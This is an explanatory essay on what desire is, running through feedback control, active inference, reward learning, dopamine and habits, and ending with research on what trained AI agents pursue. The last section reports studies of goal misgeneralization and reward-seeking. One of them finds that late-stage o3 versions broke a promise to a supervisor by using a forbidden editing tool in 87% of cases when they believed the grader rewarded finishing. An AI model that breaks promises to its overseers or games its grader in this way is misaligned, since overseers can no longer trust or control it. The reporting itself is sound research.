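The two sets of findings are compatible. Comparing different students can show that able students are more confident than weak ones and also do better, while following one student over time can show that she works less in the weeks when she feels well prepared. But the method of comparison doesn't fully explain the difference. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) reports an experiment that compared different people and found that higher self-efficacy reduced their motivation and the quality of their work, although they took on more tasks.

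These studies support the idea that effort depends on how far away a goal seems. They don't show that a desire is a reference value, because a student who maximised expected utility would also study less if she thought another hour would add little to her mark. They also don't address Bandura and Locke's point about raising targets. Vancouver agrees that people with high self-efficacy tend to set themselves harder goals.

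### Whether a regulator needs beliefs

The students in these studies have beliefs about their own abilities, while the thermostat has only a reading. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to show that even a simple controller must have more than a reading. Their paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified version of the thing it regulates.

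*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's proof falls short of what their title asserts. The proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so a more complicated regulator could work equally well without being a model. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. The 2025 paper proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, but it defines having a model differently.

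Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heating is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heating on if the temperature is 21°C or below, and off if it is 22°C or above. The theorem applies to it in three steps:

1. An observer chooses a *good set*, the combinations of thermostat state and room temperature that count as success. Here, success is any temperature from 19 to 25.
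2. The observer finds a *regulating set*, a group of combinations inside the good set that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. One such set pairs "on" with 19 to 21 and "off" with 22 to 25.
3. The observer interprets each state of the thermostat as a belief that the temperature is one of those paired with it. A thermostat that is on "believes" that the room is between 19 and 21.

These beliefs change as they should when new information arrives. If the temperature is between 19 and 21 and the heating is on, it will be between 20 and 22 a minute later. If the sensor then reports 21 or below, only 20 and 21 remain possible, which is consistent with the belief assigned to "on". The belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, because the definition lets an agent forget details. If the sensor reports 22 or above, only 22 remains, and the thermostat switches to "off". Virgo and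 colleagues prove that an observer can always assign such beliefs to a good regulator, because the system never leaves a certain set of states, and this keeps the beliefs consistent from one step to the next.

The observer has a lot of freedom in interpreting the thermostat. Pairing "on" with 21 alone and "off" with 22 alone also gives a regulating set. On that interpretation, the "on" state represents certainty that the temperature is 21. The observer chooses the goal too, since the same thermostat also keeps the room between 15 and 30, and the theorem favours neither range.

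The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and no sensors, but it keeps the door where people want it, so the theorem applies to it. Its single, unchanging "belief" is that the door is in a position from which it will stay put. A detective who rules out suspects as she finds clues has beliefs that depend on her internal state and change with the evidence. Virgo et al. place many systems between these extremes, but do not yet have a measure of how trivial a system's beliefs are.

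A good regulator therefore needs beliefs only in the sense that an observer can attribute them to it. Virgo and his co-authors argue that the patterns behind this attribution are real features of the system, but a doorstop has such patterns too. Their theorem gives even less support to realism about desire, because the good set need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Powers's reference value does correspond to something inside the agent, and changing it changes what the agent does. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 warms the room by two degrees, but the room's temperature stays the same if an observer widens the good set from 19–25 to 15–30.

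## Desire as a prediction the agent makes true

In *active inference*, an agent compares its input with a prediction, much as a thermostat compares its reading with a target, and it perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the theory from the idea that living things survive by avoiding states that would be surprising for creatures of their kind. On this view, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry, and pressing the lever makes the prediction true. Some defenders conclude that an agent needs only predictions, with no separate desires.

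### Two ways to remove an error

According to the theory, the brain uses an internal model to constantly predict its sensory input. The *sensory prediction error* is the difference between the predicted and actual input. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, describe two ways to remove this error. The brain can revise the prediction to match the world, as it does when it updates a belief, or change the world to match the prediction, as it does when it satisfies a desire.

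The choice between them depends on *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to sensory evidence. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance. Suppose a woman's hand is resting on a table, and her brain predicts that it is on a mug 30 centimetres away. Her brain estimates the hand's position by averaging the predicted position (30) and the sensed one (0), weighted by their precision. If the evidence has nine times the precision of the prediction, the estimate is

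(1 × 30 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 3 cm

The brain has mostly given up its prediction, and the hand stays where it is. If the prediction instead has nine times the precision of the evidence, the estimate is 27 cm. The prediction has hardly changed, so it still conflicts with the sensory evidence. The error triggers reflexes that move the hand, and it disappears when the hand reaches the mug.

A high-precision prediction behaves much as Michael Smith thinks a desire does. It tends to persist even when the agent perceives that it is false, and it disposes the agent to make it true.

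Some theorists extend this account of movement to motivation in general. An animal might have stubborn predictions of a full stomach and a body temperature of around 37°C. Hunger contradicts the first prediction, and eating removes the error. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this the "optimistic" version of the theory, because the agent predicts states that are good for it.

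### Choosing between plans

Reflexes can carry out a movement but can't compare plans. Junker and colleagues trace a second version of the theory, which covers decisions, to a 2015 paper by Friston and others. This version is usually a POMDP with standard observation and transition rules, but it replaces utilities with a *prior preference*, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as the agent's desire.

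In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) show how to turn rewards into such a distribution. The preferred probability of an outcome with utility u is proportional to e^(β × u), where β measures how strongly the agent favours better outcomes. If food has a utility of 1, no food has a utility of 0 and β is 2.2, the agent's preferred probabilities are 0.9 for food and 0.1 for no food.

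The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers:

risk = Σ Q(o) × ln(Q(o) ÷ P(o))

Here Q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows the plan, and P(o) is the probability the agent prefers o to have. Some versions compare hidden states instead of outcomes. *Ambiguity* is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew its state.

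Suppose the agent can always tell whether it has food, so that there is no ambiguity. It has three options, which give it food with probability 0.8, 0.4 or 1. The risk of the first is

0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = −0.094 + 0.139 ≈ 0.044

The table compares the three options with the choice of an expected-utility agent whose utility for each outcome is ln P.

| Chance of food | Expected utility | Entropy | Risk |
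|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.4 | −1.424 | 0.673 | 0.751 |
| 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

The expected-utility agent takes the certain food, but the active-inference agent takes the 0.8 gamble. Da Costa and colleagues explain that, when there is no ambiguity, the active-inference agent minimises expected surprise minus *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are. Expected surprise is the expected utility in the table with its sign reversed. The gamble has 0.439 less expected utility than the certain food but 0.500 more entropy. A gamble with a 0.9 chance of food would be better still, because its risk would be zero.

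Defenders describe the preference for entropy as keeping one's options open, which makes behaviour flexible in a changing world. That is a good reason to keep several plans available, but it doesn't apply to this example, because whether the agent eats depends on chance.

Another answer is that the agent's preferences were too weak. If β doubles to 4.4, the preferred probability of food rises to about 0.988. The 0.8 gamble then has a risk of 0.392 and certain food a risk of only 0.012, so the agent takes the certain food. Da Costa and colleagues prove that as β grows without limit, minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward, although the standard method does so only when planning one step ahead. A more elaborate method does so over any finite number of steps. But whenever the preferred probability is below 1, the agent still prefers a gamble with exactly that probability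 of food to certain food.

This oddity comes from treating a probability as a desire. If someone forecasts that an animal will eat on 90% of days and it eats every day, the forecast was too low, but the animal's desire for food is still satisfied.

Some defenders have also called expected utility theory a special case of active inference. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes this with the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The path up the first gives her a 0.6 chance of a flight from 1 km, and the path up the second a 0.4 chance of a flight from 1.5 km. Otherwise she ends up in a chasm. If her preferences follow height directly, active inference makes her indifferent, because both paths have the same expected height, 0.6 km, and the same entropy. An expected-utility agent for whom each extra metre matters less prefers the safer path. For instance,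 if utility is the square root of height, the first path is worth 0.6 and the second 0.49.

A defender could apply the same square root before turning heights into preferences, and the active-inference agent would then choose the safer path too. Conversely, *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) concedes that adjusting the reward function can make a reward-maximising agent seek information and avoid risk as an active-inference agent does. The difference in the food example is harder to remove by such adjustments, because no utility function that ranks food above no food makes an 80% chance of food better than certain food.

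### Curiosity

The theory also gives agents a motive to reduce uncertainty. Suppose an agent has no preference between seeing a red light and a green one, so each has a preferred probability of 0.5. It thinks there is an even chance that a parcel has arrived, and it can look at one of three lamps.

| Lamp | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always green | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
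| Red or green at random | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Red if the parcel has arrived, green if not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks at the third lamp, the only one from which it can learn anything. The first is too predictable, and the second is unpredictable for a reason unrelated to the parcel. We can get the same result by adding how much the agent expects to learn to how well it expects to meet its preferences. Defenders call these two quantities *intrinsic* and *extrinsic value*. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) adds a third term, novelty, for learning how the world works in general.

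An expected-utility agent can want information too. The woman in the windowless office was willing to wait to see her colleague's coat because it would help her decide about the umbrella. Kuhn makes the same point about a T-shaped maze that defenders of active inference had used to show its advantages. One arm holds a reward of 1, the other a punishment of −1, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which is which. If the agent can't leave an arm after entering it, its expected reward is 0 from guessing and 1 from looking at the cue first, so an agent that cares only about reward will look at the cue.

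Active inference differs from decision theory in the case of the lamps, where the information has no further use. A decision theorist could give learning its own utility. Defenders of active inference consider this addition ad hoc, because in their theory curiosity and the pursuit of preferred outcomes come from one quantity. This makes the theory simpler, but people may still have a separate desire to know things.

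### Whether a prediction can be a desire

Clark (2019) holds in *Beyond desire?* that a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. On his view, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, some of which bring about actions. Dewhurst (2017) notes in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* that Clark compares these predictions to Ruth Millikan's "pushmi-pullyu" representations, which both describe the world and direct action. Clark's predictions also resemble besires, except that his proposal covers all motivation, not just moral beliefs.

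Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't represent both where a person's hand is and where she wants it to be, such as on a mug. In the earlier calculation, when the prediction was precise enough to move the woman's hand, her brain estimated the hand's position as 27 cm, although it was still at 0. Giving the prediction enough weight to act as a desire leaves too little weight on the evidence for an accurate belief about where the hand is.

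Defenders accept this consequence. They propose that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence about a limb while it moves, an effect called *sensory attenuation*. Yon and colleagues reply that people can monitor a movement as they make it, and can correct a reach when something unexpectedly disturbs it. A defender might suggest that the brain gives less weight to the feeling of the arm's position but not to the sight of it. But then the brain would have one state that tracks where the hand is and another that sets where it is to be, which is the distinction Clark wanted to eliminate.

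Colin Klein raised a different doubt in 2018. Even if an agent is very confident in a prediction, it isn't clear why it should act on the prediction rather than revise it. The standard answer appeals to precision, but Klein argued in 2020 that this creates a further problem. Junker and colleagues explain the problem with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". For this prediction to motivate drinking, the agent has to keep it through hours of thirst without water, which look like strong evidence against it. But the agent has to drop it at once on learning that the water is contaminated. Bayesian updating alone would not treat the two kinds of evidence so differently, and a prediction that listed every exception would be impossibly long. A Humean can say that the agent still wants to drink and has lost only its instrumental desire for this water.

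These objections have less force against active inference models of decisions. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that these models contain desires, although models of movement need not. The mathematics of the decision models includes terms that encode what the agent wants and how strongly, though none is labelled "desire".

Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an agent that prefers seeing red to seeing blue. The agent explores its surroundings, finds only blue, and learns to expect blue everywhere. It still prefers red, because the model stores preferences separately from expectations and updates them separately, if at all. Friston and his colleagues describe preferences as prior beliefs, but they use "belief" in a technical sense, for any probability distribution. On the causal reading of direction of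 fit, the agent's preference for red is a desire, because it guides action and evidence doesn't change it.

But the separation depends on how the agent learns. Sajid and colleagues built agents that learn preferences by Bayesian updating, so they come to prefer whatever they observe most often. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village, ordering at random from the menu of the only restaurant. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it every night from then on. An agent that learned this way in the blue world would end up preferring blue. To keep its desires distinct from its beliefs, it needs a different rule for learning what it wants, and the theory doesn't include one.

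In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) tries to fill this gap with feeling. He starts with *affective charge*, which rises when an agent reduces its prediction errors faster and falls when it reduces them more slowly. This resembles Carver and Scheier's second feedback loop, which measures the rate of progress towards a goal. A higher affective charge increases the precision of the agent's plans, meaning its confidence that they will work. According to Krupnik, "raw desire" is a conscious expectation of feeling better, and it becomes a desire for something specific when it raises the precision of a particular plan. Habits and reflexes can operate without desire.

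Krupnik's account explains why wanting something feels different from merely expecting it, but it changes what desires are about. He says his raw desire for a candy is really about himself feeling better. But a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake seems to want more than to feel better himself. The account also implies that people in some sense desire the states of mind involved in depression. Krupnik accepts this, but it would be surprising if "desire" had that meaning in everyday use.

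### The dark-room problem

Hardly anything unexpected happens in a dark, silent room, so an agent that only minimised prediction error would apparently find one and stay there. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) define the "dark room" as whatever state such an agent would end up in. People and other animals don't live this way, and critics say that the explanation must include desires.

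Defenders usually reply that surprise is relative to a model. Responding to Peter Godfrey-Smith's recent version of the objection, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* stresses that models differ between species and between individuals. A creature that predicts a full stomach will make larger errors as it gets hungrier in a dark room, and it can remove them only by leaving. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, suggest that some predictions about the body have high precision from birth, while others gain it through repetition or from parents and peers. Other predictions can still override those about the body, as a hunger strike shows.

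This reply explains why hungry creatures leave the dark room, but it makes the theory hard to test. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which defends the general approach, points out that an agent whose model favoured darkness would seek out dark rooms just as "optimistically". A theorist can therefore choose a model to fit whatever an agent does. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several problems, one of which is whether the theory has any empirical content when stated so generally. Klein adds that a theory of motivation should do more than fit behaviour; it should also explain how brains manage with limited space, speed and energy.

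A second reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will explore, and so leave the dark room. But curiosity has this effect only if the agent's preference for what it observes in the room is weak enough. The lamp that is always green is a kind of dark room, and the agent in that example chose the informative lamp, but it had no preference between the colours. If its preferred probability for green were 0.9, the always-green lamp would have an expected free energy of 0.105 and the informative lamp 0.511, so the agent would stay with the green light and learn nothing.

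Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes seek surprise for the thrill of it. Useful exploration doesn't seem to explain all of this. A modeller can give an agent a preference for thrills, and Smith and colleagues simulated an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons. The version for decisions therefore has a good answer to the dark-room problem, but it relies on preferences that function as desires.

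### Comparison with Powers's loop

Active inference explains movement much as Powers did, except that the brain sends predictions to the reflexes instead of reference values. Precision resembles gain, since both determine how strongly an error affects behaviour. It would be hard to tell which theory is right from recordings of movement alone.

A room can cool to 14°C while the thermostat's target stays at 20°C, and the thermostat registers both numbers accurately. In the hand example, the brain blends the target and the evidence into a single estimate, which is wrong until the movement ends. In this respect, the thermostat separates belief from desire more clearly than the movement version of active inference does.

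The version for decisions restores that division and adds the means-end beliefs that the simple loop lacks. Suppose an active-inference agent could learn the effects of its actions, and someone swapped its heater for a cooler. The agent would find out that the machine now cools and stop using it. Unlike the simple loop, it can also rank many outcomes and look for information.

### Experiments that could tell the theories apart

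Unintended movements provide one kind of test. *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control* (Maselli et al., 2022) discusses virtual-reality experiments in which people unconsciously move an arm into line with their avatar's arm. The movement serves no goal of theirs, but it reduces the conflict between where they see the arm and where they feel it. Active inference predicts this movement, as simulations in the paper illustrate, but under a belief-desire model, they have no reason to make it. A Humean can answer that the belief-desire theory is meant to explain only intentional actions, and an unconscious drift of the arm isn't one. The result is stronger evidence for active inference as an account of movement than it is against desires.

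Choices allow a more direct comparison of active inference with expected utility theory, because only active inference assigns a value to entropy. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 20 hungry people chose between lotteries for snacks. Each lottery contained between one and four snacks that the person neither strongly liked nor disliked, with an equal chance of winning each. In half of the 300 choices, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks. Active inference predicts that people will prefer the lottery with more snacks, which has higher entropy.

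Fourteen people showed this preference to a statistically significant degree, and three significantly preferred fewer snacks. Where the two models disagreed most, 75% of choices went the way active inference predicted. Another 19 people chose between sets of colours, where the only reward was seeing one of the colours on a screen, and they tended to choose the sets with more colours. In a separate study, *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, active inference fitted the choices of 21 out of 24 people better than expected utility did, but only slightly, explaining 81% of the variation compared with 78%.

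These results are evidence against a model in which people care only about the separate value of each snack, but not against belief-desire models in general, because a person may want variety or enjoy not knowing what she will get. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could include a bonus for variety or uncertainty, and argue only that active inference gives a principled reason for it. Every lottery guaranteed a snack, so the experiment didn't test whether people would risk getting no snack in exchange for higher entropy.

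A test of that kind could be more decisive. Suppose a hungry woman likes six snacks equally and hates the idea of getting nothing. Her preferred probability for no snack is only 0.0001, and the six snacks share the rest equally. A guaranteed snack has a risk of 1.79. A lottery with a 20% chance of each of four snacks and a 20% chance of nothing has a risk of 1.67, so the theory predicts she will choose the lottery. Even if her preferred probability for no snack were one in a billion, the theory predicts she would accept an 8% chance of going hungry. An expected-utility agent who liked the snacks equally and had no taste for variety would always take the guaranteed snack. To rule out a taste for variety, researchers could first measure how much each person would give up for a wider selection when every option included a snack.

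## Reward, learning and habit

An agent that learns by *reinforcement* tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and learns which actions lead to high rewards. Unlike an active-inference agent, it doesn't start with preferences over outcomes. The designer decides what an artificial agent is rewarded for, while an animal's rewards are normally food and drink. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. As the agent's estimates of value improve, so does its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

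### The reward prediction error

The agent corrects an estimate of value by comparing it with what happens next:

reward prediction error = r + γ × V(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward, V is the estimated value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent adds a fraction of the error to its estimate for the current state. Because the formula includes the next state's estimated value, the agent can learn at every step without waiting for the final result.

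Suppose a monkey sees a light come on, reaches for a lever and receives juice worth a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the monkey corrects each estimate by half of the error. All values start at 0. The monkey can never predict the light, so the moment before it keeps a value of 0.

| Trial | Error when the light appears | Error on reaching the lever | Error when the juice arrives | New value of light | New value of lever |
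|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In the second trial, the lever already has a value of 5, so reaching it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Adding half of this error to the light's value raises it to 2.25. The juice now produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5. After many trials, the lever's value approaches 10 and the light's approaches 9. The only error left occurs when the light appears, and it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 10 = −10.

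### Dopamine as an error signal

The firing of many midbrain dopamine neurons closely resembles this error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings from monkeys that got juice for touching a lever after a light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed these responses.

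*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that later experiments found the same pattern in other species and tasks. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food produces no error. When researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in an experiment of this kind, the rats did learn about the added cue.

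Other results don't fit the formula. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons connected to different parts of the brain behave differently, and that many don't signal reward prediction errors. Some respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, although the formula gives an error of about zero. Dopamine also contributes to learning when there is no reward at all. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards were ten times further apart, which challenges the idea that animals learn a fixed amount per trial. Dopamine therefore seems to carry several kinds of error, some about what will happen rather than how good it will be.

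### Spoiling the reward

A stored value doesn't separate belief from desire. If the light's value were 4.5 instead of 9, the monkey might expect juice only half the time, or might want it half as much. An experiment can separate the two by changing what an animal wants while leaving its beliefs about means alone. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, introduced this *outcome-devaluation test* in 1981. It has three stages:

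1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. The experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, until it loses its taste for them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. The experimenter compares how often it presses with how often other rats press whose pellets are still good.

The last stage has to take place without pellets. If pressing still delivered them, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now brings something nasty. Without them, it can only know that pressing is pointless by combining its belief that pressing brings pellets with its new dislike of them. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, moderately trained rats press less once the food has been spoiled, so their pressing depends on both what they believe and what they want. After extensive training,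 rats keep pressing despite the spoiled food. Their pressing has become a *habit*, which their surroundings trigger whether or not they want the result.

Two kinds of learning could produce this difference. A *model-based* agent learns which outcomes follow its actions and calculates an action's value when it needs to. A *model-free* agent stores only a value for each action, which it corrects with reward prediction errors. Suppose pressing brings a pellet 80% of the time and a pellet is worth 10, so both agents value pressing at 8. Illness then reduces a pellet's worth to −5. The model-based agent calculates 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and doesn't press. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 8, so it presses.

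Since no pellets come during the test, the model-free agent's first error is 0 − 8 = −8. If it corrects by half each time, the value of pressing falls to 4, then 2, then 1. The value would fall the same way if the pellets were still good. A habitual rat will therefore also stop pressing eventually, and the sign of habit is that spoiling the food makes no difference to how much it presses.

The model-based agent has a means-end belief and a separate desire, as an agent in a POMDP does. The model-free agent has neither as a separate part, like the program whose only rule was to take an umbrella if the chance of rain was above 25%. But the brain may not divide the two methods this neatly. Dudhabhate and Costa note that spoiling a particular reward immediately weakens the dopamine response connected with it, whereas a stored value would change only after the animal had learned from new errors.

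Habits are awkward for the Humean theory of motivation, since a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants seems to act without the relevant desire. A Humean can say that a habitual press isn't an intentional action, or that the rat has acquired a desire to press. The first answer is more plausible, because the only evidence for the second is the pressing itself. But then the theory doesn't cover the part of everyday behaviour that is habitual.

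### Trying to produce habits in people

Overtraining has not reliably produced habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were full. The 15 people who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than the 16 who had trained for one. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce the same effect in five experiments with larger groups. Two of those experiments used Tricomi's task.

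In one of these experiments, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. The extra training did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

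Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits using a different test, in which responding prevents a reward instead of producing it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that researchers may also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if they don't reduce the value of an outcome enough. For example, someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still press the key because they would enjoy a few more, rather than out of habit.

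These failures don't show that people lack habits, since a few days in a laboratory are a poor substitute for years of routine. But they make it harder to interpret the behavior of a person who ignores devaluation. De Wit and colleagues suggest that when people with compulsive disorders ignore it, the cause may be weak control by goals rather than unusually strong habits.

### Wanting without liking

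Devaluation usually changes both how much an animal enjoys a food and how hard it will work for it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that being drawn towards a reward, which they call *wanting*, and enjoying it, which they call *liking*, depend on separate mechanisms. In their experiments, rats that had lost almost all their dopamine no longer sought food, but a sweet taste still produced the facial reactions that normally go with enjoyment.

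Research on addiction supports the same conclusion. Yon and colleagues cite Robinson and Berridge's evidence that people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Wanting also seems to differ from learning. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, point out that a loss of dopamine mainly impairs animals' performance of a task rather than their ability to learn it, which is puzzling if dopamine is only a learning signal.

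The findings count most strongly against Morillo's view that desires are episodes of pleasure, which she identified with activity in the dopamine system. If Berridge and Robinson are right, that activity is closer to wanting than to liking. The findings are less of a problem for Strawson's definition, because an addict who gets no pleasure from a drug may still be miserable without it. A defender of either view could also say that the addict has only an urge, like the man who turns on radios. That fairly describes someone who sincerely says she doesn't want the drug, but the defender would then have to accept that a state other than desire can drive a lot of purposeful behaviour, including finding a dealer and raising the money.

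Yon and colleagues use the same evidence against theories that replace desires with predictions. An addict can be motivated to take a drug that she doesn't expect to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. If a defender of active inference explained the addict's behavior with two predictions, one that she will take the drug and another that she won't enjoy it, only the first would move her to act. The theory would then again contain one state that functions as a desire and another that functions as a belief.

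### How bodily need can generate reward

The reward formula doesn't explain why food is rewarding, or why it stops being rewarding after a large meal. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) derives reward from the body's needs. Each quantity the body regulates, such as blood glucose or temperature, has a target. An animal's *drive* is its distance from these targets, and an outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

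Suppose the target is 10. An animal at level 6 has a drive of 4. If it eats 3 units of food, it reaches level 9, where its drive is 1, so the reward is +3. If it starts at level 9, the same food takes it to level 12. Its drive rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

In this simple version, each unit of food gives the same reward until the animal reaches the target. Keramati and Gutkin also allow drive to grow faster than distance, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If drive is the square of the distance, one unit gives a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 at level 6, but 4 − 1 = 3 at level 8.

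If an animal's reward is the reduction in its distance from a target level, then maximising discounted reward provably also minimises discounted distance from the target. This result depends on the discounting. Suppose the target is 10, and an animal at level 6 can either go straight to 10 or first fall to 0 and then rise to 10. The first route earns 4 and the second earns −6 + 10 = 4, so an animal that didn't discount would be indifferent between eating at once and nearly starving first. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the second route is worth only −6 + 9 = 3, so the animal eats at once.

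This kind of agent can learn to prevent an error, whereas a simple feedback loop corrects one after it appears. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, animals were given a distinctive cue each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned to do the same because warming up early kept it closer to its target temperature, which earned more reward.

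This theory explains where some desires come from, whereas the household robot's goal had no such origin. It doesn't imply that the animal represents the target or wants to reach it. A thirsty woman, for example, wants a drink but may know nothing about the concentration of her blood. The theory fits thirst better than it fits wanting a football team to win, because the body has no obvious target for that desire.

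### What trained agents pursue

An artificial agent's reward usually comes from a program that scores what it does. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the agent's internal settings. Reward can shape an agent that has no representation of it, so training on reward doesn't show that the agent wants a high score. Once training is over, the agent can go on acting without receiving any reward. Schroeder defines desire in terms of the representations that drive learning, but identifying those representations doesn't settle what the trained agent is trying to achieve.

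Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it was rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

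The agent sometimes hit the coin by accident. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels, hardly more than the baseline agent's 55.5%. How often an agent gets the coin is therefore poor evidence of whether it wants the coin.

An agent's internal value estimates can suggest a different goal from its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated value. The estimates were highest at the wall where the coin had always been, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. Its behaviour fitted the goal of moving right, its value estimates fitted the goal of reaching the wall, and neither fitted the goal of getting the coin.

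Language models also contain estimates of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1% of the units in a layer were enough to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Other units tracked changes in the model's chance of success as it reasoned. Switching off the top 1% of the first group in one layer reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75% to 37%, while switching off the same number at random did not reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. Even if it holds up, an estimate that an answer will be correct is closer to a belief about success than to a desire for it.

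A better test is to change what a model believes will earn reward and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the *grader*, the program that scores answers, rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Other copies learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, so the models had no examples of behaviour to copy.

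Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, and it often stated the choice in its written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, models increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders. When the conflict in the documents was between users and leaders, the models' choices changed much less, so they had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

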